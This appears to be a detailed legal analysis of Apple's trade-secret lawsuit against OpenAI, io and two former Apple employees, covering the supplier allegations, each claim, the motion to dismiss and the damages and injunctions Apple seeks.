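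This is a strong objection to the alleged deception, because Apple doesn't identify who made the misleading statement, when, or what they said. But Apple may not need to prove deception, because getting someone to break a duty of secrecy is also an improper means of obtaining a trade secret. Without the sentence about misleading the partner, Apple would still be alleging that OpenAI's executives knew about the restrictions and that OpenAI had the work done anyway. That version would be awkward for Apple, though, because it would make a partner it calls "trusted" look like a willing participant.

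In its Rule 9(b) argument, OpenAI neither admits nor denies that the partner did the work. It could say more in its public statement of 3 August, where it denied having or wanting any of Apple's trade secrets. It discussed Liu and Tan but didn't mention the metal finish or any supplier.

The partner's order books, invoices and emails should show whether OpenAI or io placed an order, what the partner made and which process it used. Apple also wanted early access to OpenAI's own research on metal finishes and batteries, but Judge Davila left that to ordinary discovery, as Bot Mutiny reported.

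### The battery supplier

Apple's other example concerns a supplier that works with it on manufacturing and manufacturing design, including power and batteries. Apple says OpenAI approached this supplier using Apple's internal terms and asked questions "that only Apple-insiders would know to ask". Apple says the questions were about specific confidential components that would be useful for OpenAI's hardware.

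Apple doesn't say that the supplier answered. It also doesn't quote any of the questions, so the claim that only insiders could have asked them rests on its lawyers' description. This example is therefore much weaker evidence of what OpenAI obtained than the metal finish example. Apple's theory is that OpenAI was already using a secret when it asked and was trying to get more.

That theory could work for some questions. Asking whether a supplier can make a thin battery that fits around a circuit board requires only ordinary engineering knowledge. But if OpenAI asked for the battery from a particular unreleased Apple product by its code name, it would be using information Apple hadn't made public. Many questions would fall between these two. An engineer who has spent years dealing with a supplier knows what it is good at and will probably use the names they both used before, which may be careless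 without being an attempt to steal anything.

The supplier's replies would also help show what OpenAI obtained. If the supplier said it couldn't discuss Apple's components, OpenAI may have obtained nothing, though it would have known not to ask again. If the supplier sent a specification, Apple would have specific information to look for in OpenAI's designs.

### Tan's emails and the "key Apple supplier"

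Apple alleges that in the months before he left the company in 2024, Tan met "OpenAI or its collaborators" and discussed meetings with a key Apple supplier (paragraph 9). Apple says he also sent himself emails about suppliers and the industry during this period.

Apple makes these allegations in the complaint's introduction but doesn't return to them in the section on Tan, where a reader would expect the dates, the supplier's name and some quotations. The sentence about meetings is also ambiguous. Tan might have been describing meetings he had attended for Apple, which could have revealed confidential plans, or he might have been arranging for a new company to meet the supplier. California law generally lets people prepare to start a business before they leave their jobs, as long as they don't use their employer's secrets. "Collaborators" is just as vague, and could mean the people with whom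 Tan founded io later that year.

The emails could be better evidence, depending on what was in them. Tan would have known the names of Apple's main suppliers, but he would be less likely to remember hundreds of prices, production capacities or contract terms. A file of those would be useful to a new hardware company. The industry summaries sound less sensitive, since Apple's staff may have compiled them partly from public information.

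Apple doesn't say that the key supplier was the metal-finishing partner or the battery company, or that anyone used Tan's emails to approach either. Such a link would greatly help Apple's case, because an email with the partner's contact details and terms, followed by an order from io to the same partner, would connect something Tan took to something OpenAI received.

### Suppliers that both companies use

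Apple says that in 2025 OpenAI announced a production partnership with Foxconn and engaged Luxshare and Goertek for components. It cites published sources for this, not its own investigation. These relationships add little to Apple's other allegations about suppliers. OpenAI is free to buy skills that the three companies developed themselves, and Apple doesn't accuse any of them of misconduct or identify any of them as the metal finisher or the battery supplier.

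OpenAI's November countersuit accuses Apple of "unlawfully pressuring vendors not to work with OpenAI", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *OpenAI Countersues Apple* (Tsai, 2026). OpenAI also alleges that Apple has been "coercing and threatening" shared suppliers and demanding to know which of their staff work on OpenAI projects, according to *OpenAI Countersues Apple, Accusing It of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Faisal, 2026). These allegations, like Apple's, are unproven.

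Apple called the counterclaims "a transparent attempt to distract" and said the court had already ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information. The court did issue that order, but Apple left out that OpenAI had agreed to the restriction, as Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*.

The companies could be describing some of the same conversations. If Apple suspected that a supplier had used Apple's process for OpenAI, it would naturally ask who had worked on the job. A supplier that depends on Apple's orders might take the question as a threat, and Apple might have meant it as one.

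Apple can easily defend barring suppliers from using its own finishing process for other customers, but a ban on working for OpenAI at all would be much harder to justify as protection for a secret. In the complaint, Apple refers to "exclusivity arrangements" with its partners as well as confidentiality, but doesn't explain what those arrangements cover. The suppliers could explain, but they may be reluctant to testify, since most of them would presumably like to keep Apple's business and win some of OpenAI's.

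## On what legal grounds does Apple hold each defendant liable, and how does OpenAI answer?

Apple makes four trade-secret claims under the DTSA and two claims for breach of the IPA.

| Claim | Defendant | Legal ground | Paragraphs | What Apple says the defendant did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Liu | DTSA | 86–98 | Got into Apple's systems without permission, took files, discussed secret projects with Peng and used what he learned at OpenAI |
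| 2 | Tan | DTSA | 99–111 | Used code names and interviews to extract secrets, and used Apple's know-how in OpenAI's hardware work and hiring |
| 3 | OpenAI | DTSA | 112–124 | All of the above, plus using secrets to approach suppliers and inducing partners to break their agreements with Apple |
| 4 | io | DTSA | 125–137 | The same list as for OpenAI, word for word |
| 5 | Liu | Breach of the IPA | 138–147 | Kept a laptop and files, downloaded more, and coached Peng on copying files |
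| 6 | Tan | Breach of the IPA | 148–156 | Used confidential information in interviews, told candidates to bring Apple work, and kept information for a competitor's benefit |

Apple repeats its list of allegations against OpenAI for io, and some are odd when applied to io. For example, Apple alleges that io had "unauthorized access to Apple's confidential systems", but the only person it describes getting such access is Liu, who joined OpenAI about six months after OpenAI bought io.

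Apple's claims against Liu, Claims 1 and 5, ask only for preliminary orders. His employment contract sends disputes with Apple to arbitration (a private hearing in place of a court) but lets Apple ask a court for a preliminary injunction. Apple says in a footnote that it had to sue him in this court to seek one against all the defendants together. An arbitrator may therefore decide whether Liu is liable to Apple, even though the evidence about him is also central to the case against OpenAI.

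### The contract claims as a fallback

In paragraph 87, Apple says that any item that turns out not to be a trade secret is still confidential information under "Apple's IPA and other applicable contracts and laws". It repeats this sentence in its claims against Tan, OpenAI and io. But only the two men signed the IPA, and Apple doesn't accuse the companies of breaching any other contract.

If a jury decides that Liu's thousand-page compilation contains nothing a competent engineer wouldn't already know, Apple would lose its trade-secret claim over that file, but Liu could still have broken his promise not to take Apple's proprietary documents. Apple also says the IPA required him to return its property, including the laptop, and for that claim it wouldn't have to prove that the laptop held anything secret.

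Liu and Tan seem to have signed different versions of the agreement. The passages Apple quotes from Tan's version forbid him to take documents or to use or disclose Apple's information, but they don't mention asking other people for it. Apple argues that Tan used its information to make his requests. That argument works for a request that used a code name he learned at Apple, but it is weaker for a request to bring a battery.

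Apple could have tried to hold the companies liable for inducing employees to break their contracts. It may not have done so because California's trade-secret statute displaces most other state-law claims based on taking information, except contract claims.

Apple's fallback, the contract claims, also depends on the trade-secret claims to stay in federal court. Breach of contract is a state-law claim, and Apple, Liu and Tan are all Californian, so a federal court can hear claims 5 and 6 only because they arise from the same facts as the DTSA claims. According to iClarified, OpenAI argued in its August reply brief that Judge Davila should decline to hear the contract claims if the DTSA claims fail. Apple could then sue Tan in state court in Santa Clara County, but it would have to start a new case.

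### From an employee's act to the company's

A company acts through people, so the court has to decide whose acts count as OpenAI's. Suppose the kettle engineer keeps her thermostat spreadsheet when she moves to the rival firm. If it stays on a drive at home and nobody else at the firm knows about it, the firm has done nothing wrong. If her new boss asked her to bring it, the firm has acquired it improperly. If she uses it at work without telling anyone, the firm may still be liable, because employers are generally responsible for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work. Federal judges in California have allowed that theory in trade-secret cases.

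Apple doesn't name that theory in its complaint and instead alleges that OpenAI itself acquired and used the secrets. Apple also calls OpenAI "the beneficiary of every act described above". That wouldn't be enough by itself, because the DTSA covers acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, and a company can benefit from an employee's theft without doing any of these.

Liu's downloads are hard to attribute to OpenAI on the complaint alone. Apple doesn't allege that anyone at OpenAI asked him to make them, and it says he told Peng about the laptop within hours of leaving Apple. The later allegation that he ran an Apple schematic through a simulator for work on power conversion isn't in the July complaint. It would help Apple much more, because he would have been using the schematic in the course of his job.

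Tan's conduct is much easier to attribute to OpenAI, because he runs its hardware division and acts for the company when he interviews candidates. Apple would have to show that he knowingly extracted a secret in an interview, but not that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or anyone else knew about it. Apple also refers to "senior executives" using code names in interviews, but names only Tan.

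Apple must also show that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that the information was secret and that someone had obtained it wrongly. Paragraph 120 gives three grounds for this:

- **The exit document.** Apple says it refers to employees' duties under the IPA, so people at OpenAI who read it knew what recruits had promised. This is decent evidence that they knew about the duty, but it doesn't show that they knew about any particular breach.
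- **Recruits who avoided Apple's exit checks.** Their behaviour says more about what they knew than about what OpenAI knew.
- **OpenAI's leaders knew about Apple's restrictions on its partners.** This is the most useful of the three, because it bears directly on the metal-finishing allegation.

OpenAI could contest even the last ground. A company is normally treated as knowing what its officers know about matters relevant to their work, but the usual American rule makes an exception for facts an officer has promised someone else to keep secret. Apple describes Tan's knowledge of the partner's restrictions as confidential, so OpenAI could argue that the exception applies. That argument would be much weaker if Tan ordered the work himself, and Apple doesn't say whether he did.

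Apple also doesn't say whether OpenAI Foundation or OpenAI Group PBC employs Liu and Tan, or what each of the two organisations did.

### Is io OpenAI's "alter ego"?

Courts normally treat a parent company and its subsidiary as separate, even when the parent owns all of the subsidiary. Under California's alter ego rule, a judge can ignore the separation if the two have such "unity of interest and ownership" that they aren't really separate, and if treating them as separate would be unfair.

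Paragraphs 31 and 32 of the complaint follow this test closely, but Apple offers few facts to support them. The shared address and Brendan Herron's two roles are common in corporate groups. Judges also look for signs such as mixed bank accounts, a subsidiary without enough money to pay its debts, or a failure to keep proper company records, none of which Apple alleges.

The complaint is also inconsistent about dates. Apple says in paragraph 29 that io was operating as a team inside OpenAI "by no later than" the acquisition, but in paragraph 31 it says, on information and belief, that OpenAI controlled io "at all relevant times". If Herron was already running io in 2024 while working for OpenAI, that would be good evidence of early control. But Apple doesn't say when he took the job at io, and if OpenAI installed him after the acquisition, his role isn't evidence that it controlled io earlier.

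Apple's unfairness argument, that io could otherwise carry on through another shell company, is also weak. Apple has sued io individually, and a federal injunction also binds anyone who knows about it and helps a defendant break it.

The alter ego claim therefore matters mainly for anything io did before OpenAI bought it. Tan has been an OpenAI executive since the merger, so Apple doesn't need the claim to connect his recent interviews to OpenAI. It may need the claim for the metal-finishing work, which Apple doesn't date.

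### The February letter

On 23 February 2026, Apple's lawyer Gabriel Gross emailed OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, with the subject line "Former Apple Employees at OpenAI Retaining Non-public, Confidential, and Proprietary Information". The email matters legally because the warning makes it harder for OpenAI to say later that it had no reason to know.

Apple says OpenAI never responded. OpenAI says Apple's lawyers "emailed the wrong person after confusing two Asian last names" and never raised the specific allegations in the lawsuit.

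The emails OpenAI published don't support its claim about the wrong person. Gross meant his first email for Chang. He misdirected only a second one, sent 13 minutes later and meant for Wang, a former Apple employee. The next morning he explained the mistake and referred again to "my email and letter from yesterday". Apple's in-house lawyer confirmed that Gross's firm was acting for Apple and told Chang to send the firm any further questions. By then Chang knew that the approach was genuine and whom to answer.

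John Gruber made much the same point in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Responds to Apple’s Lawsuit and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), and called the misdirected email an "inconsequential mistake".

OpenAI didn't publish the letter, so it is unclear how much Chang learned from it. The only letter in the list of attachments is one to Wang, and the layout leaves some doubt about which email it was attached to. If Gross attached Wang's letter to his first email by mistake, OpenAI would have a somewhat better excuse for not replying. Even then, Chang would have known from the subject line what Apple was worried about.

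A general warning gives a company reason to look for a problem, but may not show that it knew about a particular file. Liu had started using his leftover access two weeks before Gross's letter, but Apple doesn't say that the letter mentioned him. From 10 July, OpenAI could read about the circuit-board presentation and the metal-finishing process in the complaint, so it would have great difficulty claiming ignorance about any later use of either.

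OpenAI also uses the episode against Apple, arguing in its reply brief that a company suffering continuing harm wouldn't have waited months after February, according to iClarified. That is a fair point about urgency, but it has less bearing on whether anyone took a secret. Apple says it spent the time investigating.

### What California lets people take to a new job

California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872. Under section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code, a contract that stops someone from working in a lawful trade is void, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. An Apple engineer can therefore leave and immediately start designing a competing product.

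California courts also reject "inevitable disclosure", a doctrine accepted in some other states that lets an employer block a former employee from taking a new job if the employee could hardly avoid using the employer's secrets in it. In 1995 a federal appeals court in Chicago relied on the doctrine to keep William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager, out of a job at the drinks maker Quaker for several months. The court based its decision on what Redmond knew about PepsiCo's plans, not on any document he had taken.

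A California appeal court refused to follow that approach in 2002, when the lock maker Schlage tried to stop a former sales executive from working for a competitor, Kwikset. The judges said the doctrine would give an employer a non-compete agreement that the employee had never signed. Similarly, an injunction under the DTSA can't prevent someone from taking a job, and any conditions it places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows.

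So Apple can't win by arguing that Tan must be using its secrets because he knows them and now designs devices for OpenAI. Apple comes close to that argument in all four trade-secret claims, where it accuses the defendant of "deploying Apple's institutional knowledge" in developing hardware. Unless Apple connects that phrase to a particular secret, the phrase describes what any experienced employee does in a new job. Apple seems to know this, since it doesn't ask the court to remove anyone from OpenAI.

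Mark Lemley, who drew a similar distinction between hiring Apple's staff and using documents they took, told Reuters that the lawsuit could become "a very big case". By that distinction, OpenAI is in the wrong if it used the files Liu downloaded. The interviews are harder to classify because a candidate can reveal a secret without handing over a document.

California's policy also limits the IPA. Employers can enforce ordinary confidentiality agreements, but in 2020 a state appeal court refused to enforce one so broad that it would have kept a man from working in securities trading. Tan could make a similar argument if Apple tried to treat everything he learned in 24 years as proprietary, but it wouldn't help Liu much with files he downloaded after he left.

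### xAI's failed lawsuit against OpenAI

OpenAI has already defeated one trade-secret lawsuit over people it hired. Elon Musk's xAI sued it in the same federal court in September 2025, accusing it of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. OpenAI first moved to dismiss the case on 2 October (*Notice of Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The case went to Judge Rita Lin.

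In a notice at the end of January 2026, Lin said she was inclined to dismiss the case "in full" because xAI hadn't provided enough facts to show that OpenAI itself "directly acquired, disclosed, or used" xAI's secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* (2026).

Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI on 24 February, the day after Gross wrote to Chang. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" but instead to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She dismissed both the DTSA claim and a claim under California's unfair competition law, according to Mealey's *Judge Dismisses xAI’s Employee Poaching, Trade Secrets Claims Against OpenAI* (2026).

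Lin gave xAI until 17 March to amend its complaint. The trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler (2026) said in *xAI v. OpenAI Motion to Dismiss Granted* the court's reasoning made clear that xAI would have to do more. xAI asked for six extra months to strengthen its allegations, didn't get them, and filed a new version in March.

In June Lin dismissed that version too, without leave to amend. She found that xAI still hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. She said that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, and that xAI was trying to make "routine" parts of hiring look improper, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

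Lin's rulings don't bind Davila, but he will probably take them seriously. Apple sued weeks after the June decision, so its lawyers had the chance to include more about OpenAI's own conduct in the complaint.

The supplier episode differs most from what Lin described. Apple alleges that OpenAI had an outside company carry out a secret process and received the results. If that is true, OpenAI itself acted, regardless of what its recruits brought with them. The allegation's weakness is its lack of detail about who arranged the work and when.

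Tan's role is another difference. Lin saw eight employees and no misconduct by the company, whereas Apple accuses the executive in charge of OpenAI's hardware. Some of what he allegedly did, such as asking a candidate about her past projects, resembles the "routine" questions that Lin accepted. Using a code name to ask an Apple employee about the plan for an unannounced product is harder to call routine.

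The requests for parts are less clearly different. Davila could see them as a way to discuss past work using a physical example, although carrying a circuit board out of the office isn't the same as talking about one.

Other allegations look much like xAI's. The number of people OpenAI hired proves little in either case, and both plaintiffs object to presentations about past projects. Apple's claim that departing employees emailed themselves files "at OpenAI's instruction or for its benefit" also has the weakness that Lin identified, because an employee can act for OpenAI's benefit without OpenAI doing anything.

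Like xAI, Apple accuses an individual, Liu, of taking files and asks the court to hold his new employer responsible. But Liu allegedly took them while he was already working for OpenAI. Daring Fireball, citing Apple's request for a preliminary injunction, reported that he took 37 documents and accessed the storage five times, the last on 27 April. The alleged timing makes it more plausible that he wanted the files for his new job, though it doesn't show that OpenAI knew.

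Overall, Apple has a better chance than xAI had of getting past a motion to dismiss, mainly because of Tan and the supplier.

### The motion to dismiss

OpenAI's lawyers set out their main arguments before they filed the motion. In a 20 July email to Apple's lawyers, quoted by Daring Fireball, Patrick Curran of the law firm Quinn Emanuel said Apple was attacking "ordinary business practices (used widely across the industry)" and complaining about situations it had caused itself. He also objected that Apple seemed to want hundreds of OpenAI employees to fill in questionnaires before Apple had identified any secrets.

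OpenAI filed its motion to dismiss on 5 August, arguing that Apple had failed to show that it owned "a protectable trade secret" or to "plausibly allege misappropriation" by any defendant, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). It also blamed Apple's loose data policies for information leaving with departing staff, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants Apple’s trade-secrets case thrown out*.

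A judge deciding this kind of motion assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, sets aside bare conclusions, and asks whether the rest makes a plausible case. Apple relied heavily on this standard in its opposition of 19 August. According to MacRumors, Apple said OpenAI was raising factual disputes that should wait until after discovery. Apple also objected to the text messages, interview guide and website that OpenAI had attached to its motion.

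Apple is probably right about much of that material. Judges can consider documents that a complaint relies on, so OpenAI can reasonably argue that Davila should see the full text of messages that Apple quotes in part. But the Ninth Circuit warned in *Khoja v. Orexigen* (2018) against using such documents to dispute the facts a plaintiff alleges. An interview guide that makes Tan's questions look better would be useful at trial, but it wouldn't make Apple's version implausible.

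OpenAI's 21-page reply of 26 August asked Davila to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would prevent Apple from filing it again. Its argument about Liu shows how hard it is to win a dismissal at this stage. According to iClarified, OpenAI said Apple employees had directed the downloads for Apple's benefit and had used Liu's login to download documents themselves. It said the "LOL" message went to an Apple employee after a colleague had asked for help finding documents.

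All of this may be true, but Apple alleges in the July complaint that Liu knew he had no right to be in the system, and Davila has to accept that allegation as true for now.

The explanation also doesn't fit the later dates well. In its request for a preliminary injunction, Apple accepted that Liu had helped former colleagues, but said this "cannot explain" the repeated downloads. OpenAI published no messages from after 5 March. Peng left Apple on 16 April, so if Liu got into the storage again on 27 April, he wasn't helping her with her work there. Someone else at Apple could have asked him for help, but OpenAI hasn't published a message in which anyone did.

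Gruber slightly overstates the case against OpenAI, though. He says that the published messages explain only Liu's use of iCloud, and that the downloads came from a separate service, which he believes is Box. But on 5 March Liu told former colleagues to look in "our team box folder", so if that service is Box, one exchange did concern it.

OpenAI's objection that Apple describes its harm in boilerplate is fairer. The paragraphs on harm are almost identical for all four trade-secret claims, and none mentions a lost sale or a product that OpenAI launched sooner. Apple could reply that it can't measure the effect of secrets on a device that nobody can buy yet.

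As the complaint is written, the claims against Liu look most likely to survive dismissal. The claim against OpenAI should probably survive too, at least in part. The claim against io looks weakest because Apple mostly repeats its allegations against OpenAI. But courts usually let a plaintiff amend after a first dismissal, as one did for xAI, and Apple has gathered more evidence since July. It could add the simulation and a detailed list of secrets to an amended complaint.

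Davila was due to hear the motion on 1 October. It was on the agenda for 14 October instead, alongside Apple's request for a preliminary injunction, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple, OpenAI Head to Court in High-Stakes AI Trade Secret Fight* (2026). The motion was still pending in mid-October, and it is unclear whether he has ruled since.

On 14 October OpenAI asked for time to investigate possible counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*, and it filed them on 27 November. Defendants usually file counterclaims with their answer to the complaint, which normally isn't due until the judge decides their motion to dismiss. Davila may therefore have denied the motion at least in part by then, or OpenAI may have decided not to wait for a ruling. The July 2027 trial date doesn't show whether Davila has ruled, because judges often schedule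 a trial while a motion to dismiss is pending.

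## What damages and court orders does Apple ask for?

Apple ends its complaint with a list of 13 requests, called a prayer for relief. It asks the court for orders restraining the defendants and for money, but it doesn't name a sum.

| No. | What Apple asks for | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judgment against all the defendants | General |
| 2 | Preliminary and permanent injunctions against actual or threatened misappropriation | Order |
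| 3 | Preliminary and permanent injunctions against possessing, using or disclosing its trade secrets and confidential information | Order |
| 4 | A preliminary injunction against altering or destroying evidence | Order |
| 5 | The return of its property, and an end to any access to or use of its trade secrets | Order |
| 6 | A declaration that the defendants have no right to use its information | Order |
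| 7 | Damages for its actual loss from misappropriation and breach of contract | Money |
| 8 | The defendants' unjust enrichment, meaning what they gained from the wrong, including costs they avoided | Money |
| 9 | A reasonable royalty instead of other damages | Money |
| 10 | Exemplary damages, which punish wilful and malicious conduct | Money |
| 11 | Interest for the periods before and after judgment | Money |
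| 12 | Legal fees and costs | Money |
| 13 | Anything else the court considers proper | General |

The rules for most of these are in section 1836(b)(3) of title 18, the part of the DTSA on remedies. State law governs damages for breach of contract.

### The orders

A preliminary injunction would restrain the defendants until final judgment, and a permanent one would restrain them afterward. Before granting a preliminary injunction, a federal judge considers whether Apple is likely to win, whether it is likely to suffer irreparable harm (harm that money can't put right later) in the meantime, which side has more to lose, and what the public interest requires.

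Apple says little in the complaint about why money wouldn't be enough. It gave its main reason in its August motion for a preliminary injunction, where it said that if OpenAI builds Apple's secrets into its products, Apple could end up competing "against its own trade secret technologies" (quoted in Fortune). That danger is greater for a method that dozens of engineers have learned than for a file on one laptop.

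OpenAI says an injunction is "completely unnecessary" because it neither has nor wants Apple's secrets. If that is true, an order not to use them would have little effect on OpenAI, but the searches needed to check its compliance could be very expensive.

OpenAI might also argue that Apple waited too long. This defence, called laches, applies when a plaintiff's unreasonable delay harms the defendant. Biermann (2026), in *Apple’s trade secret attack on OpenAI to put onboarding hygiene*, reported that the defence would probably focus on the earliest allegations about Tan, with OpenAI saying that Apple stood by while OpenAI spent heavily on hardware. Patricia Dyck, a lawyer quoted in the article, thought this "a very weak" argument, partly because new acts of misappropriation restart the clock. The DTSA also gives an owner three years to sue after it discovers, or should have discovered, the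 misappropriation, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1836*. Apple sued less than three years after Tan left in March 2024.

Requests 2 and 3 overlap, but request 3 also covers confidential information that isn't a trade secret. Apple has no obvious ground for permanently barring OpenAI and io from using such information, since neither signed the IPA. OpenAI can still agree to such a restriction, and in October it accepted a temporary one.

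Request 3 would also forbid "possessing" the information. California law doesn't treat merely possessing a trade secret as misappropriation, according to a legal commentary published by Mondaq. A ban on possession still makes sense for files that someone took improperly, because the circuit-board presentation would be easy to use later if it stayed on Liu's computer, but the ban can't work for what Tan remembers.

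Any order would have to be much more precise than the request in Apple's complaint. Federal rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without just referring to the complaint. If the order only barred OpenAI from misappropriating Apple's trade secrets, an OpenAI engineer wouldn't know which circuit to avoid. Apple would have to supply a list, such as the 481 secrets it was alleging by December. But showing the full list to OpenAI's engineers would teach them the secrets, so outside lawyers or experts would probably have to check OpenAI's designs against it.

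Requests 2 to 5 extend to anyone "in active concert or participation" with the defendants, which could include Apple's suppliers. If the metal-finishing partner knew about an injunction and ran Apple's process for OpenAI again, the judge could punish it for contempt of court.

Apple asks for the order to preserve evidence to last only until the case ends. The defendants already have a general duty to keep relevant evidence, but violating a court order is more serious. Apple's allegation that Liu told Peng to have devices "restored" explains why it wants the extra protection.

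Apple's request for the return of its property covers laptops and any parts that candidates left behind at interviews, as well as files. The complaint asks OpenAI to return proprietary materials, although Star-Telegram's *Apple's lawsuit threatens to disrupt OpenAI's bid to rival the iPhone* says Apple wants them destroyed. Destroying them now could breach the order Apple wants on preserving evidence, while returning a digital file leaves the original in place. A workable order might have a forensic expert keep one copy as evidence and remove the rest. The DTSA lets a judge require active steps like these to protect a secret.

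The declaration in request 6 would settle whether the defendants have permission to use Apple's information, but it wouldn't forbid anything. It might be useful because OpenAI says Apple employees directed Liu's downloads. However, Apple could win on the question of permission through its other claims, so the declaration probably wouldn't add much.

### The money

Under the DTSA, a court can calculate compensation in two ways. It can add the owner's actual loss to the defendant's gain, excluding any gain already counted in the loss, or it can award a reasonable royalty instead.

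Apple's actual loss may be hard to prove, because OpenAI had no device on sale when Apple sued and so couldn't have taken customers with one. Apple alleges that it has lost competitive advantage and that its secrets are worth less. A secret can lose all its value if it becomes public, but Apple doesn't accuse OpenAI of publishing anything. When one more company learns a secret, the loss in value is real but much harder to measure.

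Damages based on OpenAI's gain look more promising for Apple, since that gain includes any money OpenAI saved. If the rival kettle-maker used the stolen spreadsheet to skip two years of thermostat tests, it gained the cost of those tests, even if it never sold a kettle. Apple says the defendants enriched themselves "by avoiding the substantial investment Apple has made". But the correct measure is what OpenAI would have spent to develop the same information, not Apple's total spending on hardware.

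Courts also disagree about when a trade-secret owner can recover avoided costs as damages. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), a federal appeals court in New York threw out an award of about $285 million in avoided costs because the secrets had kept their value and the owner already had an injunction against further use. That ruling doesn't bind Judge Davila, and some other appeals courts have accepted avoided costs more readily. But if he followed *Syntel*, a strong injunction could reduce Apple's damages.

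A reasonable royalty is roughly the price that the owner and a user would have agreed for a licence. Apple would be very unlikely to have licensed its metal finish to a future competitor, so the two sides' experts would have to estimate the price of a hypothetical deal. The DTSA allows this royalty only for disclosure or use, so Apple couldn't claim one for the thousand-page compilation if Liu downloaded it but nobody ever used or disclosed it.

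In rare cases, a court may also let a defendant keep using a secret for a limited time if it pays a royalty, according to PolicyRisk's *§1836 Civil Proceedings*. Apple doesn't ask for this, but OpenAI might if its device were already on sale when it lost and withdrawing the device would be unfair.

Apple says in its claims against Tan, OpenAI and io that it will prove the amount of damages at trial. *Apple sues OpenAI over ‘pervasive’ theft of trade secrets* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes the damages as unspecified. Federal rules require a plaintiff to give the other side a calculation of its damages early in the case, so OpenAI may see a figure long before the public does.

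Exemplary damages are added to compensation and can be up to twice its amount. The judge can award them only if the misappropriation was both wilful and malicious, and even then can award less than the maximum or nothing. Malicious usually means that the defendant intended to harm the trade secret's owner or knowingly disregarded the owner's rights.

Apple calls the conduct of OpenAI and io "willful and malicious", but in its claim against Tan it says only "willful" (paragraph 109). That isn't enough under the DTSA. The omission may be a mistake, because request 10 uses both words for all the defendants, and Apple could correct it by amending the complaint. Apple would still need evidence of malice, and might point to the exit checklist as a sign that Tan knew he was helping people evade Apple's rules.

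Matthew Kohel, another lawyer quoted by Biermann, expects Apple to use Liu's "LOL" message to show malicious intent. The message is better evidence that Liu knew he shouldn't have access than that he wanted to harm Apple. Apple doesn't seek damages from Liu in this court, so the message matters for exemplary damages only if the court holds OpenAI responsible for Liu's state of mind.

California law doesn't allow exemplary damages for breach of contract, so winning the contract claim wouldn't increase them. Apple also couldn't collect twice from Tan for the same loss by winning both the contract and trade-secret claims.

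Legal fees follow a similar rule to exemplary damages. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, but a judge may order a defendant who acted wilfully and maliciously to pay the trade-secret owner's reasonable fees. The judge could also order Apple to pay OpenAI's fees if Apple made its trade-secret claims in bad faith, which losing the case wouldn't by itself show.

### An example with invented figures

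Suppose a jury finds that OpenAI's misappropriation cost Apple $200 million and gained OpenAI $500 million. Apple's loss already includes $100 million of that gain, which is profit from customers who would otherwise have bought an Apple product. These figures are invented and are not estimates of what Apple's case is worth.

| Step | Invented amount |
|---|---|
| Apple's actual loss | $200 million |
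| OpenAI's gain, minus the overlap ($500 million − $100 million) | $400 million |
| Compensation ($200 million + $400 million) | $600 million |
| Maximum exemplary damages (2 × $600 million) | $1.2 billion |
| Maximum total | $1.8 billion |

Interest and legal fees could come on top. If the misappropriation wasn't wilful and malicious, Apple would get only the $600 million.

Counting the $100 million overlap twice would raise the compensation from $600 million to $700 million, and would raise the most OpenAI could owe by $300 million, to $2.1 billion. If Apple took a royalty instead, the royalty would replace the whole $600 million, and the maximum exemplary damages would be twice the royalty.

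### Why Apple asks for less from Liu

Because of the arbitration clause in Liu's contract (footnote 14 of the complaint), Apple asks the court only for temporary orders against him. These would require him to preserve evidence, stop acquiring or using Apple's information, and return his copies. Apple would have to seek damages or a permanent injunction against him from an arbitrator, unless both sides agreed to stay in court.

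In the prayer, however, Apple asks for judgment, permanent injunctions and damages against "Defendants" without making an exception for Liu. In the paragraphs about him, it says he unjustly enriched himself and acted wilfully and maliciously, but it leaves out the statements about seeking damages that appear in its claims against the others. The wording of the prayer is therefore probably just loose drafting.

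Including Liu in the request for a preliminary injunction lets one judge examine the same devices and messages only once and impose matching terms on everyone.

The arbitration clause may not cost Apple much money. Few engineers could pay hundreds of millions of dollars, and Apple can still seek damages from OpenAI for what Liu did if it shows that the company is responsible. A bigger difficulty is that an arbitrator and a jury might disagree about the same facts, such as whether Apple employees gave Liu permission to download the files. Arbitration is also usually private, so the public might never learn what the arbitrator decided about Liu.

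Apple mentions no arbitration clause in Tan's contract, and it asks the court for damages and a permanent injunction against him.

### What Apple doesn't ask for

Apple doesn't expressly ask the court to stop OpenAI from launching a device or hiring Apple's employees.

A hiring ban would probably fail, because both the DTSA and California law protect people's freedom to change jobs. The law firm MBHB thinks Apple focused its complaint on specific conduct, such as keeping devices and downloading files, to avoid conflict with California's policy. MBHB's *Apple v. OpenAI* (2026) also cites a case in which Apple benefited from that policy, *Hooked Media Group v. Apple* (2020), where a California appeals court said that employees who draw on knowledge and skills from an old job haven't necessarily misappropriated a trade secret.

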